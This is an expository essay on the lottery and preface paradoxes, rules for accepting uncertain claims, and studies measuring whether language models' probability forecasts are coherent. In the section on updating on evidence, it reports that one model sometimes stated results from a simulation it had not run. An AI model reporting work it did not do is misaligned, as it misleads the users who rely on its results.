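The philosopher Henry Kyburg published the lottery paradox in 1961. Suppose an agent knows that a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner, and its acceptance threshold is 0.99. Its credence that ticket 1 will lose is 0.999, so it accepts that claim. It accepts the same about every other ticket. If it then combines these claims, it accepts that all 1,000 tickets will lose. But it is certain that one of them will win, so it has accepted a contradiction.

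Three plausible principles clash here:

- An agent should accept every claim in which its credence is above the threshold.
- An agent that accepts two claims should also accept their conjunction. Philosophers call this closure under conjunction.
- An agent should never accept a contradiction.

Raising the threshold does not solve the problem. Lin and Kelly (2012) point out in *A geo-logical solution to the lottery paradox, with applications to conditional logic* that any threshold t below 1 fails for a fair lottery with more than 1/(1 − t) tickets. A threshold of 0.99 fails once there are 101 tickets, and a threshold of 0.9999 fails once there are 10,001.

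Some philosophers reply that nobody should accept that a ticket will lose, because the only evidence is statistical. The preface paradox, which David Makinson published in 1965, is harder to dismiss on those grounds. An author has carefully checked every claim in a long book and accepts each of them. The author also knows that long books nearly always contain mistakes, and so accepts that at least one of the claims is false. The author has good evidence for each of these beliefs, but they cannot all be true. Suppose the book makes 400 claims, the author has a credence of 0.99 in each, and the claims are independent. The probability that all of them are true is 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 0.02. With a threshold of 0.95, the author should accept every claim and also accept, with a credence of about 0.98, that at least one is false.

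### How uncertainty adds up

Adams and Levine (*On the uncertainties transmitted from premises to conclusions in deductive inferences*, 1975) define the uncertainty of a claim A as the probability that it is false, so u(A) = 1 − c(A). They state that the uncertainty of a conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of the premises that entail it.

The proof needs only the probability axioms. Suppose that A₁, …, Aₙ together entail B. If B is false, at least one premise must be false as well. So not-B entails "not-A₁ or … or not-Aₙ", and since no claim is more probable than what it entails,

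u(B) ≤ c(not-A₁ or … or not-Aₙ)

The probability of an "or" is never greater than the sum of the probabilities of its parts, because the sum counts a case twice if two parts are true in it. Therefore

u(B) ≤ u(A₁) + … + u(Aₙ)

If an agent has a credence of 0.95 in each of 20 claims, the probability that all 20 are true could be 0, because the uncertainties add up to 20 × 0.05 = 1. This happens if exactly one claim is false and each is equally likely to be the false one, as in a lottery where one of 20 tickets wins. If the claims are independent, the probability that all are true is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. To guarantee a probability of at least 0.95 that all 20 are true, whether or not they are independent, the agent needs a credence of 0.9975 in each, which leaves an uncertainty of 0.05/20 = 0.0025 per claim.

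| Number of claims | Lowest probability that all are true, at 0.95 each | Probability if independent, at 0.95 each | Credence in each that guarantees 0.95 for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.975 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.995 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.9975 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.006 | 0.9995 |

Knowing that the claims are independent barely lowers the credence each one needs. With 20 independent claims, each still needs a credence of about 0.9974 for the credence in all of them together to reach 0.95. If a true claim earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0, a threshold of 0.95 suits a penalty of 19 points for an error, while 0.9975 suits a penalty of 399. An assistant that will use its answers as premises therefore has to be much more careful than one that only has to get each answer right.

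The bound describes the worst case. If an assistant copied all 20 claims from one handbook, they might be either all true or all false, and the probability that all are true could be as high as 0.95. A conclusion can also be more probable than the conjunction of its premises, because it may be true even if some of them are false. Adams and Levine also conclude that the lottery paradox depends on using many premises. A conclusion that follows from only two premises, each with probability 0.99, has a probability of at least 0.98.

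*Degradation in Probability Logic* describes Angelo Gilio's result that, for several common forms of argument, adding premises also widens the range of possible probabilities for the conclusion. Suppose an assistant has a credence of 0.9 that a mushroom is edible if the user has described its gills correctly, and 0.9 that the description is correct. The probability that the mushroom is edible is at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. It is at most 0.91, because the mushroom might be edible even if the description is wrong. Now suppose the 0.9 for "edible" depends on the user having described three features correctly, and the assistant gives 0.9 to each description. The probability that all three are correct could be as low as 0.7, so the range for "edible" widens to between 0.63 and 0.93.

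### How many claims it takes to reach a contradiction

The same bound shows when a set of accepted claims is safe from contradiction. If n accepted claims cannot all be true, their conjunction has a probability of 0 and an uncertainty of 1. Each has a credence above t, so its uncertainty is below 1 − t. By the bound,

1 < n(1 − t), so n > 1/(1 − t)

Fewer than 1/(1 − t) accepted claims therefore cannot contradict one another. With a threshold of 0.75, a contradiction requires at least 5 claims, and with a threshold of 0.99 it requires at least 101. Hawthorne and Bovens (1999), in *The preface, the lottery, and the logic of belief*, use variations on the two paradoxes to work out this relationship between belief and credence. An agent's threshold can also be inferred from what it accepts. If an agent accepts that a given ticket will lose in a fair lottery with 101 tickets, but not in one with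 100, its threshold must be between 0.99 and about 0.9901.

This guarantee is useful for an assistant that stores only a few claims, but it ensures only that the claims are consistent, not that they are true. Suppose the threshold is 0.95 and the assistant has stored 20 claims, each with a probability of 0.951. The claims cannot contradict one another, yet the probability that all of them are true could be as low as 0.02. For an assistant that stores thousands of claims, even consistency is not guaranteed, so it needs a different rule for accepting claims or a restriction on how it combines them.

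One could restrict the threshold rule to cases where it produces no contradiction. Lin and Kelly formalize a simple version, in which an agent whose accepted claims are inconsistent accepts nothing uncertain. This is drastic for an assistant with a large memory, because considering a lottery together with everything else it had stored would force it to withdraw its claims about mushrooms as well.

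### Leitgeb's stable beliefs

A more principled way to keep closure is to accept only claims that would survive new evidence. *The Stability Theory of Belief* (Leitgeb, 2014) defines a claim as stable if its credence would stay above 0.5 whatever the agent learned, as long as what it learned was compatible with the claim. This is a condition on credences, not on whether a model sticks to an answer when a user disputes it. The agent chooses one stable claim as its strongest belief and accepts everything that follows from it. Since all the accepted claims follow from one claim that could be true, they are consistent and closed under conjunction.

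There is a simple test for stability. Call the most detailed possibilities that the agent distinguishes "worlds", and suppose there are finitely many, each with some probability. A claim with a credence below 1 is stable exactly when each world in which it is true is more probable than all the worlds in which it is false combined. This is because the most damaging evidence compatible with the claim rules out every world where the claim is true except the least probable one, and rules out none of the worlds where it is false. The claim then keeps a credence above 0.5 only if the one remaining world where it is true is more probable than all the worlds where it is false combined.

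Suppose an assistant thinks that a mushroom is a chanterelle with probability 0.6, a false chanterelle with probability 0.3 or a poisonous jack-o'-lantern with probability 0.1. "It is a chanterelle" is stable, because 0.6 is more than 0.3 + 0.1. This is the strongest belief the theory permits. Now suppose the assistant learns that there are two species of chanterelle in the area and divides the 0.6 equally between them. It still has a credence of 0.6 that the mushroom is a chanterelle, but the belief is no longer stable:

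| Claim | Worlds distinguished | Least probable world in the claim | Everything outside it | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chanterelle | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Yes |
| Chanterelle or false chanterelle | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | Yes |
| Chanterelle | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | No |
| Chanterelle or false chanterelle | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | Yes |

The strongest belief the assistant may now hold is that the mushroom is either a chanterelle or a false chanterelle. The mushroom is no less likely to be a chanterelle than before, and the only change is that the assistant now distinguishes two kinds.

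The change would not matter to an assistant with an acceptance threshold of 0.85, which would accept the weaker belief, with a probability of 0.9, in both cases. But that belief stops being stable if the assistant also distinguishes the four possible results of two tosses of a fair coin. Each world then splits into four, and the least probable world in "chanterelle or false chanterelle" has a probability of 0.075, which is less than the 0.1 outside it. No uncertain claim is stable any more, although the coin has nothing to do with mushrooms. To keep both the threshold and closure, Leitgeb accepts that belief depends on how the agent divides up the possibilities. It seems a serious drawback if irrelevant distinctions can change what the agent should accept.

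The theory avoids the lottery paradox for the same reason. If the worlds are the 1,000 possible winners, each has a probability of 0.001 and none is more probable than any other, so the agent accepts nothing about which tickets will lose. If the agent instead distinguishes only whether ticket 1 wins, it accepts that ticket 1 will lose.

Stability has a considerable advantage for a system that reasons in long chains. If the system's strongest belief has a credence of 0.9, then everything it deduces from that belief has a credence of at least 0.9, however many steps the deduction takes. But the system must decide at the start which possibilities to distinguish, and it may end up with very little to reason from. The earlier example of 20 independent claims, each with a credence of 0.95, has 2²⁰ possible worlds, about a million. The most probable world, in which all 20 claims are true, has a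 probability of only 0.36. The only uncertain stable belief is that at least one of the claims is true, so an assistant that had stored 20 well-supported claims could not rely on any particular one of them.

### When the plain threshold rule is closed

Flaminio, Godo and colleagues (2025), in *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change*, keep the ordinary threshold rule and ask when the claims it accepts are closed under deduction. A conclusion deduced from a single accepted claim is at least as probable as that claim, so closure can fail only when claims are conjoined. They find that if the threshold is above 0.5 and every world has nonzero probability, the accepted claims are closed exactly when one of them entails all the others and each world in which that claim is true is more probable than all the worlds in which it is false taken together. The test for Leitgeb's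 stable beliefs uses the same condition.

Raising the threshold doesn't always help, because it can make a closed set of accepted claims no longer closed. In the original mushroom example, the probabilities are 0.6 for chanterelle, 0.3 for false chanterelle and 0.1 for jack-o'-lantern. At a threshold of 0.55, the strongest claim the assistant accepts is "chanterelle", and the set is closed. At 0.65, it no longer accepts "chanterelle", but it still accepts "chanterelle or jack-o'-lantern" at 0.7 and "chanterelle or false chanterelle" at 0.9. Together these entail that the mushroom is a chanterelle, so the set is not closed. At 0.75, the assistant drops the claim at 0.7 and the set is closed again.

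Flaminio and colleagues also prove that if the strongest accepted claim is true in n worlds, its probability must be more than n/(n + 1). A system that leaves more questions open therefore has to be more confident in the conjunction of the claims it accepts. If an assistant accepts eight of ten yes-or-no claims, and every combination of answers is possible, four combinations remain open, and the conjunction of the eight needs a probability above 0.8. If it accepts only two, 256 combinations remain open, and the conjunction of the two needs a probability above 0.996.

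A system could check this condition before starting a chain of reasoning and adjust its threshold if the condition fails. The check is easy with three kinds of mushroom but harder with 20 yes-or-no claims, which give about a million worlds. For the 20 independent claims at 0.95, no threshold of ordinary strictness would meet the condition.

Flaminio and colleagues describe another method, which changes the credences themselves as little as possible until the accepted claims are closed. It is closely related to Jeffrey conditionalization, which gives a claim a new credence and keeps the proportions among the other possibilities. In the example with a threshold of 0.65, raising the credence in "chanterelle" from 0.6 to 0.7 would be enough. This is reasonable if new evidence supports the higher credence. If the only reason is to close the accepted claims, the new credence is too high to be calibrated,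 because only 60% of such mushrooms are chanterelles.

### Lin and Kelly's ratio rule

Lin and Kelly replace the threshold on a claim's probability with a comparison between rival answers to a question. The agent divides the probability of each answer by the probability of the likeliest answer, and rejects every answer whose ratio is at or below a cutoff. It then accepts that the truth is among the remaining answers, along with everything that follows from this. The likeliest answer has a ratio of 1, so the agent never rejects it, and its accepted claims never contradict one another. Levi had proposed the same rule in 1996, though he saw it only as a rough approximation to another one.

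With the original mushroom probabilities, the ratios are 1, 0.5 and about 0.17. If the cutoff is 0.6, the assistant rejects the two lookalikes and accepts that the mushroom is a chanterelle. Dividing the chanterelles into two species changes the ratios to 1, 1, 1 and about 0.33, so the assistant rejects only the jack-o'-lantern. The ratio rule is as sensitive as Leitgeb's theory to this division of the answers, but it gives a better result for the coin toss. The toss splits every answer in the same proportions and leaves the ratios unchanged, so the assistant keeps its beliefs about the mushroom.

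The ratio rule also handles new evidence better than a threshold does. Suppose an assistant with a threshold of 0.8 gives a probability of 0.62 to a chanterelle and 0.19 to each lookalike. It accepts that the mushroom is not a false chanterelle and that it is not a jack-o'-lantern, since each claim has a probability of 0.81. If its beliefs are closed, it must also accept that the mushroom is a chanterelle. The user then reports a feature that rules out jack-o'-lanterns. The probability of a chanterelle rises to 0.62/0.81, or about 0.77, but the probability that the mushroom is not a false chanterelle falls to the same number, which is below the threshold. The assistant therefore stops accepting that the mushroom is a chanterelle, just after learning something that made it more likely. This cannot happen under the ratio rule, because ruling out one of the less likely answers does not change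 the ratios between the others.

The rule can accept claims that are probably false. In the lottery where Steve has 480 tickets and 520 other people have one each, each other person's probability of winning is 1/480 of Steve's, a ratio of about 0.002. Even with a strict cutoff of 0.01, the agent rules out all 520 and accepts that Steve will win, at a credence of 0.48. Lin and Kelly intend this, since they regard accepted claims as a summary of the agent's credences and not as new information to treat as certain. An assistant that recommends mushrooms needs a stronger guarantee. It could shrink the cutoff as the number of answers grows, or also require a minimum probability for its strongest accepted claim.

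For the 20 independent claims, each with a probability of 0.95, the most likely answer to "Which of these claims are true?" is that all of them are. An answer on which one particular claim is false is 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053, times as likely, and each further false claim multiplies this ratio by 0.053 again. With a cutoff of 0.1, the assistant accepts all 20 claims, although the probability that they are all true is 0.36. With a cutoff of 0.01, it accepts only that at most one of them is false, which has a probability of 0.74. This is much more informative than the single belief that Leitgeb's theory allows, but the assistant still doesn't know which claims it can rely on.

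What the agent accepts also depends on the question. Lin and Kelly give the example of a lottery with four tickets and a cutoff of 1/3. If the question is whether ticket 1 will lose, losing has probability 0.75 and winning has probability 0.25. The ratio of winning to losing is exactly 1/3, which is low enough for the agent to reject winning and accept that ticket 1 will lose. If the question is which ticket will win, all four answers are equally probable, so each has a ratio of 1 and the agent rejects none of them.

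This is awkward for a system with a shared memory. Suppose many users each ask an assistant whether their own ticket will lose. The assistant could accept each claim relative to the question it answers, but if it stored the claims together and reasoned from them, the lottery paradox would return. To use the ratio rule safely, the assistant has to record which question each claim answered. Before combining claims from different questions, it has to form a joint question, work out the probabilities of the answers and apply the rule again.

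### Why closure makes acceptance depend on the question

Lin and Kelly prove that if an agent decides whether to accept each claim based only on its credence in that claim, it cannot keep closure, accept uncertain answers and remain consistent all at once.

Suppose a rule like this accepts "chanterelle" at a credence of 0.9, and an agent has credences of 0.9 in a chanterelle, 0.1 in a false chanterelle and 0 in a jack-o'-lantern. The agent accepts that the mushroom is a chanterelle, so it also accepts that the mushroom isn't a false chanterelle. Because the rule depends only on the credence in the claim, it must reject "false chanterelle" whenever the credence in it is 0.1. The same argument with the two lookalikes swapped shows that the rule must also reject "jack-o'-lantern" whenever the credence in it is 0.1.

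An agent with credences of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 rejects both lookalikes, so closure requires it to accept that the mushroom is a chanterelle at a credence of 0.8. Repeating the argument from 0.8 shows that the rule accepts "chanterelle" at 0.6, then at 0.2 and finally at 0. Another round shows that the agent must accept "chanterelle" whatever its credences are. If the rule also accepts "false chanterelle" at some credence below 1, the agent must always accept that too, which is a contradiction.

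Lin and Kelly conclude that acceptance should depend on the question. They also show that a weaker requirement, that accepted claims stay accepted when a question becomes more detailed, leads to contradictions if the acceptance rule obeys Adams's widely used logic of conditionals. But their proof equally supports giving up closure. As they note, a plain threshold rule that does not require the agent to accept conjunctions gives the same verdict for every question, and the agent never accepts a contradiction as a single claim.

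### Giving up closure under conjunction

Kyburg chose this solution, and Foley also defended it. For each ticket, the agent accepts that the ticket will lose. It also accepts that one ticket will win, but does not accept that all the tickets will lose, because its credence in that is 0. The agent knows that its accepted claims cannot all be true. Foley did not think this makes the agent irrational, and the preface paradox supports him. An author who withdrew every claim in a book because one of them is probably wrong would lose hundreds of true claims to avoid a few false ones.

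The agent can still draw conclusions from a single accepted claim. With more premises, it has to check that the conclusion is probable enough. This check is essential for a system that reasons automatically, because in classical logic a contradiction entails everything. A program that applied all the rules of deduction to the 1,000 lottery claims and "one ticket will win" could derive that a poisonous mushroom is edible. The uncertainty bound prevents this because the derivation needs all the lottery claims. Their uncertainties add up to 1, so the conclusion's probability could be as low as 0.

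Makinson later described rules for uncertain inference as "lossy" in the subtitle of *Logical Questions behind the Lottery and Preface Paradoxes*. Conjunction can be treated as a lossy rule, which an agent may use as long as it keeps track of the loss. If acceptance requires a credence above 0.95 and every premise has a credence of 0.99, an assistant can safely accept a conclusion from four premises, because the conclusion's credence is guaranteed to be at least 0.96. With five premises, the guarantee is only 0.95, which is too low. The assistant may still be able to accept the conclusion, but it would have to estimate the conclusion's probability directly.

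To keep track of the loss, the system has to store a credence with each claim. If it stores only the words "this is a chanterelle", later steps will treat the claim as certain, and a chain of conclusions that each looked acceptable can end in one that is almost certainly false. Storing the premises behind each conclusion also helps, because it lets the system avoid counting the same uncertainty twice. Suppose one conclusion depends on premises A and B and another on A and C, and each premise has an uncertainty of 0.01. The uncertainty of each conclusion is then at most 0.02, and adding these limits gives 0.04. But this counts A twice. There are only three premises, so the uncertainty of the two conclusions together is at most 0.03.

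Even with good records, the guarantee weakens as a chain grows, unless the system gets new evidence along the way. Suppose an assistant works through four stages, each relying on five new premises with a credence of 0.99, and then combines the results. The 20 premises guarantee only that the final conclusion has a credence of at least 0.80. Now suppose the assistant can check the result of each stage directly, for example by running a test on a piece of software, and each check justifies a credence of 0.99 in that result. The final conclusion then depends on four claims at 0.99, so its credence is at least 0.96.

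## How coherent are the probabilities that language models give?

The rules for combining accepted claims assume that credences obey the laws of probability. In September 2026, Andrews and Sarkar tested how closely forecasts by 15 language models obey these laws. They treated each stated probability as the price of a bet and calculated the largest profit that a bookmaker could guarantee by betting against the model. The profit is zero if the forecasts are coherent.

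### The largest guaranteed profit

Suppose a model gives probabilities p₁, …, pₙ to n events. The first step is to list the most detailed outcomes that these events distinguish. Let M_ij be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it does not. The bookmaker chooses a stake b_i for each event, which is positive for a bet on the event and negative for a bet against it. Its profit in outcome j is

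Σ b_i (M_ij − p_i)

where the sum runs over the events. The bookmaker wants the stakes that make its profit in the worst outcome as large as possible. Doubling every stake would double the profit, so the absolute values of the stakes may add up to at most 1. This is a linear program, a kind of optimization problem that computers can solve efficiently.

The largest profit the bookmaker can guarantee equals the distance from the model's forecast to the nearest coherent one. Take any coherent forecast, with probabilities q₁, …, qₙ, and let its distance d from the model's forecast be the largest difference between q_i and p_i for any event. If the coherent forecast were right, the bookmaker's expected profit would be Σ b_i (q_i − p_i). This is at most d, because no difference is larger than d and the stakes add up to at most 1. A guaranteed profit can't exceed an expected one, so it is also at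 most d. The minimax theorem shows that the bookmaker can reach this limit for the nearest coherent forecast.

In one of Andrews and Sarkar's examples, a model forecast a stock's return on the next day, measured in standard deviations. It gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, but their probabilities sum to 0.7833. If a ticket pays $1 when the return falls in its range, a bookmaker trading at the model's probabilities can buy a third of a ticket on each narrow range for a total of $0.2611 and sell a third of a ticket on the wide range for $0.2722. The bookmaker owes the same amount on the wide range as it wins on the narrow ones, so it keeps $0.0111 whatever the return is. Raising both narrow probabilities by 0.0111 and lowering the wide one by the same amount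 would make the three forecasts coherent.

### Forecasts of stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar used 100 stock-days, two stocks on each of 50 dates between August and December 2025. The prompt gave the model the stock's previous 60 daily returns but not the stock's name. The next day's return could fall into one of four ranges, which combine into 14 events, excluding the impossible and certain ones. The model gave a probability for each event in a separate session, as if 14 users had each asked one question. With all the variations on this design, the study collected 365,100 answers.

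The most coherent model was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, against which the bookmaker's guaranteed profit averaged 0.002 per dollar staked. Rounding could account for at most 0.00005 of this. The least coherent was Mistral Small 3.2, with an average of 0.199. A model that answered 0.5 to all 14 questions would give the bookmaker 0.25.

The models differed much less in accuracy, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216. A forecaster who knew nothing about the stock and gave each range a probability of 0.25 would be perfectly coherent and would score 0.214 whatever the return. Some models with incoherent forecasts were about as accurate as that forecaster. Still, the more coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between the two measures. Some of the models may have seen the actual returns in training, which could improve their results on both. GPT-OSS-120B did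 not have this advantage because it was released before the period began.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, a 2025 study by Daniel Paleka and co-authors, also found that coherence correlated with accuracy. The study checked forecasts of negations, conjunctions and conditional probabilities. Andrews describes its measure as the improvement in a model's score that an adversary could guarantee by correcting the model's forecasts, whatever the outcome. Even models that reasoned at length before answering showed substantial violations. The checks cover selected relations between forecasts, while the linear program covers every constraint that the probability axioms place on the chosen events. Both studies built on earlier work, including that of Betz and Richardson (2023), who made small models more coherent by training them on their own output, and Zhu and Griffiths (2024),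 who found systematic incoherence in several model families.

Andrews and Sarkar investigated what makes GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts less coherent and found that questions linking events were one cause. When they asked about two stocks together as well as separately, the bookmaker's guaranteed profit rose by 0.0024. Part of that rise could come from the extra questions, since more bets can never reduce the bookmaker's best profit, so they also compared question sets of equal size. The profit was about 0.001 higher for two stocks and about 0.002 higher for two days when the probabilities of the joint events had to add up to the probability of one of the single events.

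The wording of the prompt also affected coherence. Listing how often past returns had fallen in each range made the forecasts more coherent, but telling the model to count those frequencies itself and then use its judgment made them much less coherent. Incoherence also increased when the prompt included the company's name, a news headline, or a remark unrelated to the stock, such as that the user had drunk coffee that morning or had a phone battery at 70%. The worst remarks, which included a user's gut feeling that the probability was about 70%, increased incoherence about tenfold. Averaging five answers to each question helped only a little, because the model gave the same answer all five times for 95% of the questions.

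The incoherence almost disappeared when the model answered all 14 questions in one prompt. *From Prompts to Posteriors* reports a similar effect for questions about politics, technology and entertainment. It tested three models for three faults: giving different probabilities to two descriptions of the same event, giving probabilities that don't sum to 1 for exhaustive alternatives, and giving an event a higher probability than something it entails. When the questions were asked in separate conversations, almost every model showed each fault in more than half of the cases. When they were asked in a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed such faults in 3 of 30 cases and Gemma 4 31B in 1 of 30.

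These models can evidently apply the rules when they can see their other answers. But this does not help two users who ask related questions in different conversations, and it does not make the first answer more accurate.

### Negations and partitions

*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) compared Jev with Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model, on 160 items. Jev is a commercial decision model designed to answer a question with a probability instead of text. Most of the items were questions about whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither, and the rest were about what a medical study had concluded. Exactly one of three labels applied to each item. For each label, the study paired the statement that it applied with the statement that it did not, which gave 480 pairs.

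One set of Qwen's probabilities came from the first token of its yes-or-no replies, and the other from probabilities that it stated. The table shows how far the two probabilities in a pair were from summing to 1, and how often both were on the same side of 0.5.

| Model and method | Average distance of the sum from 1 | Pairs with both above 0.5 | Pairs with both below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 31 | 1 |
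| Qwen, stated probability | 0.122 | 47 | 10 |
| Qwen, first token | 0.293 | 4 | 196 |

The guaranteed profit per dollar staked is half the distance in the table, or about 3 cents for Jev and 15 cents for Qwen's first-token probabilities. A program that used Qwen's first-token probabilities with an acceptance threshold of 0.5 would accept neither a statement nor its negation in 41% of the pairs.

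Jev was not coherent either. Its answers vary slightly when a question is repeated, but that variation would explain a distance of only 0.013. Most of the incoherence was in uncertain cases. The average distance was 0.142 when Jev's probability for the statement was between 0.3 and 0.7, and 0.018 when it was at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. Qwen's first-token probabilities were not more coherent when they were close to 0 or 1. For example, they averaged 0.11 for the statement that the label "entailment" applied and 0.42 for the statement that it did not, although the two should sum to 1.

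Jev's yes-or-no probabilities for all three labels summed to 1.14 on average, because it gave the labels a mean probability of 0.38 instead of one third. This error is larger than the one for negation pairs because the excess of about 0.05 per label is counted three times instead of once. When Jev chose between the labels in a single question, its probabilities always summed to 1, but they differed from its yes-or-no probabilities by 0.09 on average. An acceptance threshold that works for one question format may therefore be wrong for the other.

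### Open-ended answers

Coherent probabilities for different answers to a question such as "Who directed this film?" cannot sum to more than 1, even though the question has no fixed list of answers. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, had a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model answer each of 1,500 short factual questions 16 times, then added up its confidence in the different answers it gave to each question. The total differed from 1 by an average of 5.1 when the model stated its confidence, and by 4.1 with P(True), in which the model checks its own answer. Totals like these occur when a model gives several incompatible answers and is almost certain of each. If confidence is instead measured as the share of the 16 answers that agree, the total is always 1, so passing this test is not evidence that the model is coherent.

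Matta and colleagues also used questions with two steps, such as where the director of a film was born. They checked whether the confidence in the final answer equaled the confidence in the correct director multiplied by the confidence in the birthplace, given that director. When they measured confidence by agreement, the confidence in the final answer differed from this product by an average of 0.257. For 31% of the questions, the model was more confident in its answer to the full question than in its answer to the second step after learning the correct result of the first. Stated confidence differed from the product by only 0.060, mainly because nearly all the stated values were close to 1, so their products were too.

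The 31% figure probably overstates how incoherent the model was. Suppose a model wrongly believes, with credence 0.9, that a famous person directed the film, and knows where that person was born. It will then be about 90% confident in its answer to the full question. If the true director is obscure, the model may be only 30% confident about that person's birthplace. Matta and colleagues would count this as a violation, but the two credences are about different people and can come from a single probability distribution. The product test has the same problem, since the model has low credence in the correct director but high confidence in its own final answer. A better test would use only questions where the model gets the first step right.

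### The model or the elicitation?

Matta and colleagues point out that a coherence test checks two assumptions at once, that the model has coherent credences and that the elicitation reports them faithfully. If the test fails, at least one assumption is false. They suggest testing the elicitation by rewording the question. If the numbers stay the same and still break the laws of probability, the fault is more likely to be in the model. But when they measured confidence by agreement, rewording a question changed it by an average of 0.163. They still attribute the violations they found with this method to the model, which their own standard doesn't justify.

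The results for Qwen3.8-27B show how much the elicitation method can affect measured coherence. Its first-token probabilities for a statement and its negation summed to 0.74 on average, while its stated probabilities summed to 1.05. At least one method must mismeasure the model's credences, if it has any. Some of Jev's error on negations may be due to wording. Its probabilities for equivalent statements, such as "the label is not neutral" and "the label is either entailment or contradiction", differed by 0.060, almost as much as its average error on negations.

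Apparent incoherence sometimes comes entirely from the measurement. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, asked small models questions in Russian and English. In one version, a letter that marked an answer option matched the first token of the Russian word for "true", so the procedure recorded the opposite of the model's answer. Dragonevskiy noticed the error because the guaranteed profit between formats looked suspicious, and discarded the run.

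He also shows that perfect text prediction can produce incoherent credences. Suppose half the writers of a training text assert a claim and half deny it. Those who assert it produce 60% of the formal writing, and those who deny it produce 60% of the informal writing. A model that predicts this text perfectly should give the claim 0.6 after formal wording and 0.4 after informal wording. If a user asks the same question in both styles, a bookmaker can buy a ticket from the model at $0.40 and sell it back at $0.60, for a sure gain of $0.20. The two credences should not differ, because the style of a user's question is no evidence about whether the claim is true, even though the style of the training text is evidence about its writer. More training text of the same kind would not remove the difference, because the model's predictions are already correct.

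This may help explain why the models Dragonevskiy tested were often more coherent within one format than between formats. For Qwen2.5-7B, the guaranteed profit from betting on differences between its answers to Russian yes-or-no questions and English true-or-false questions averaged 6.4 cents per dollar staked. But he chose this comparison after seeing the data, so it only weakly supports his explanation.

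An error in eliciting a model's probabilities can harm someone who acts on them as much as an error in the model itself. For training purposes, Andrews would count violations that come from rewording. The difference between the two kinds of error matters more when choosing a remedy, because retraining a model won't fix a faulty way of reading its answers.

### Updating on evidence

Researchers have also tested whether models conditionalize, which means updating their probabilities on new evidence according to Bayes' theorem. The odds after learning the evidence should equal the odds before, multiplied by how much more likely the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. If the odds that a mushroom is edible are 2 to 1, and poisonous mushrooms are three times as likely as edible ones to turn blue when cut, then seeing the flesh turn blue should change the odds to 2 to 3.

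In 2025, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues measured these quantities in separate conversations and combined them into a Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*). They tested models from five families that had been pre-trained but not yet trained as assistants. Larger and more capable models updated more consistently with Bayes' theorem. Imran and colleagues take this as evidence that these models form more coherent pictures of the world, though even the largest may still update incorrectly.

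*From Prompts to Posteriors* compared models with an exact Bayesian calculation. In one task, the model tried to identify one of 40 animals by asking up to 20 yes-or-no questions. The calculation used the model's own judgments about how likely each answer was for each animal, so the comparison tested only whether the model was consistent with itself. In the other, the model had to identify one of eight invented proteins from the results of up to six experiments. The prompt supplied all the probabilities, so the calculation gave a correct answer to compare with the model's.

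When five open models had to answer without reasoning first, they ended both tasks giving the true answer a probability at least 30 percentage points below the Bayesian value. The three newer models did much better when they could reason. Gemma 4 31B matched the Bayesian values on the protein task, and its updates about animals were mostly consistent for up to 10 questions.

In a harder version of the protein task, the probabilities had no exact formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified that it needed a simulation but could not run one, and it sometimes reported results from a simulation it had not run. Once it could write and run Python code, it came close to the correct probabilities. The calculations are impressive, but the task supplied every probability that went into them. A user who describes a mushroom supplies no such numbers, so the model has to estimate them, and if its estimates are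 bad, its answer can be wrong even when it applies Bayes' theorem perfectly.

### Training against a Dutch book

Coherence can be tested without knowing the correct answers, so developers could train models on questions that nobody can answer yet. Andrews proposes generating sets of related events, asking a model for their probabilities and penalizing it by the largest profit that someone betting against those probabilities could guarantee. The sets would include different descriptions of the same event, so the model would also have to give an event the same probability however it is worded. He reports no experiment of his own.

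Dragonevskiy tried a version of this on small models. He trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on simple facts, with and without a penalty for incoherent answers to negations and to the same question in two formats. The table gives averages over ten runs, except for training with only a Dutch book penalty, which had four. The reasoning questions required the model to combine comparisons, such as inferring that A is older than C because A is older than B and B is older than C.

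| Training | Profit on negations | Profit between formats | Facts correct | Reasoning questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 | 55% | 73% |
| Facts | 0.282 | 0.116 | 83% | 94% |
| Facts and Dutch book penalty | 0.003 | 0.043 | 79% | 70% |
| Facts, Dutch book penalty and Brier penalty | 0.0015 | 0.041 | 85% | 91% |

Trained with the Dutch book penalty alone, the model became far more coherent but less accurate. In two of the four runs, its answers to the reasoning questions were no better than chance. Dragonevskiy found two ways this training could go wrong. A model could give 0.5 to every claim, or it could give extreme credences that agreed with one another but had little to do with the truth. Both satisfy a penalty that checks only negations and rewordings. Checking larger sets of events would catch the first, since four mutually exclusive events cannot all have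 a probability of 0.5. But it would not catch a model that gave each of them 0.25 regardless of the evidence.

Adding a penalty based on the Brier score for claims known to be true or false made the training more reliable, although 2 of the 10 runs still missed Dragonevskiy's standard for stability. With both penalties, the model answered 85% of the facts correctly, compared with 83% with neither, a difference within the variation between runs. In a separate test, the Brier penalty alone accounted for some of the improvement on negations but none of the improvement between formats. The Dutch book penalty therefore seems to have made the model more coherent without making it noticeably more accurate.

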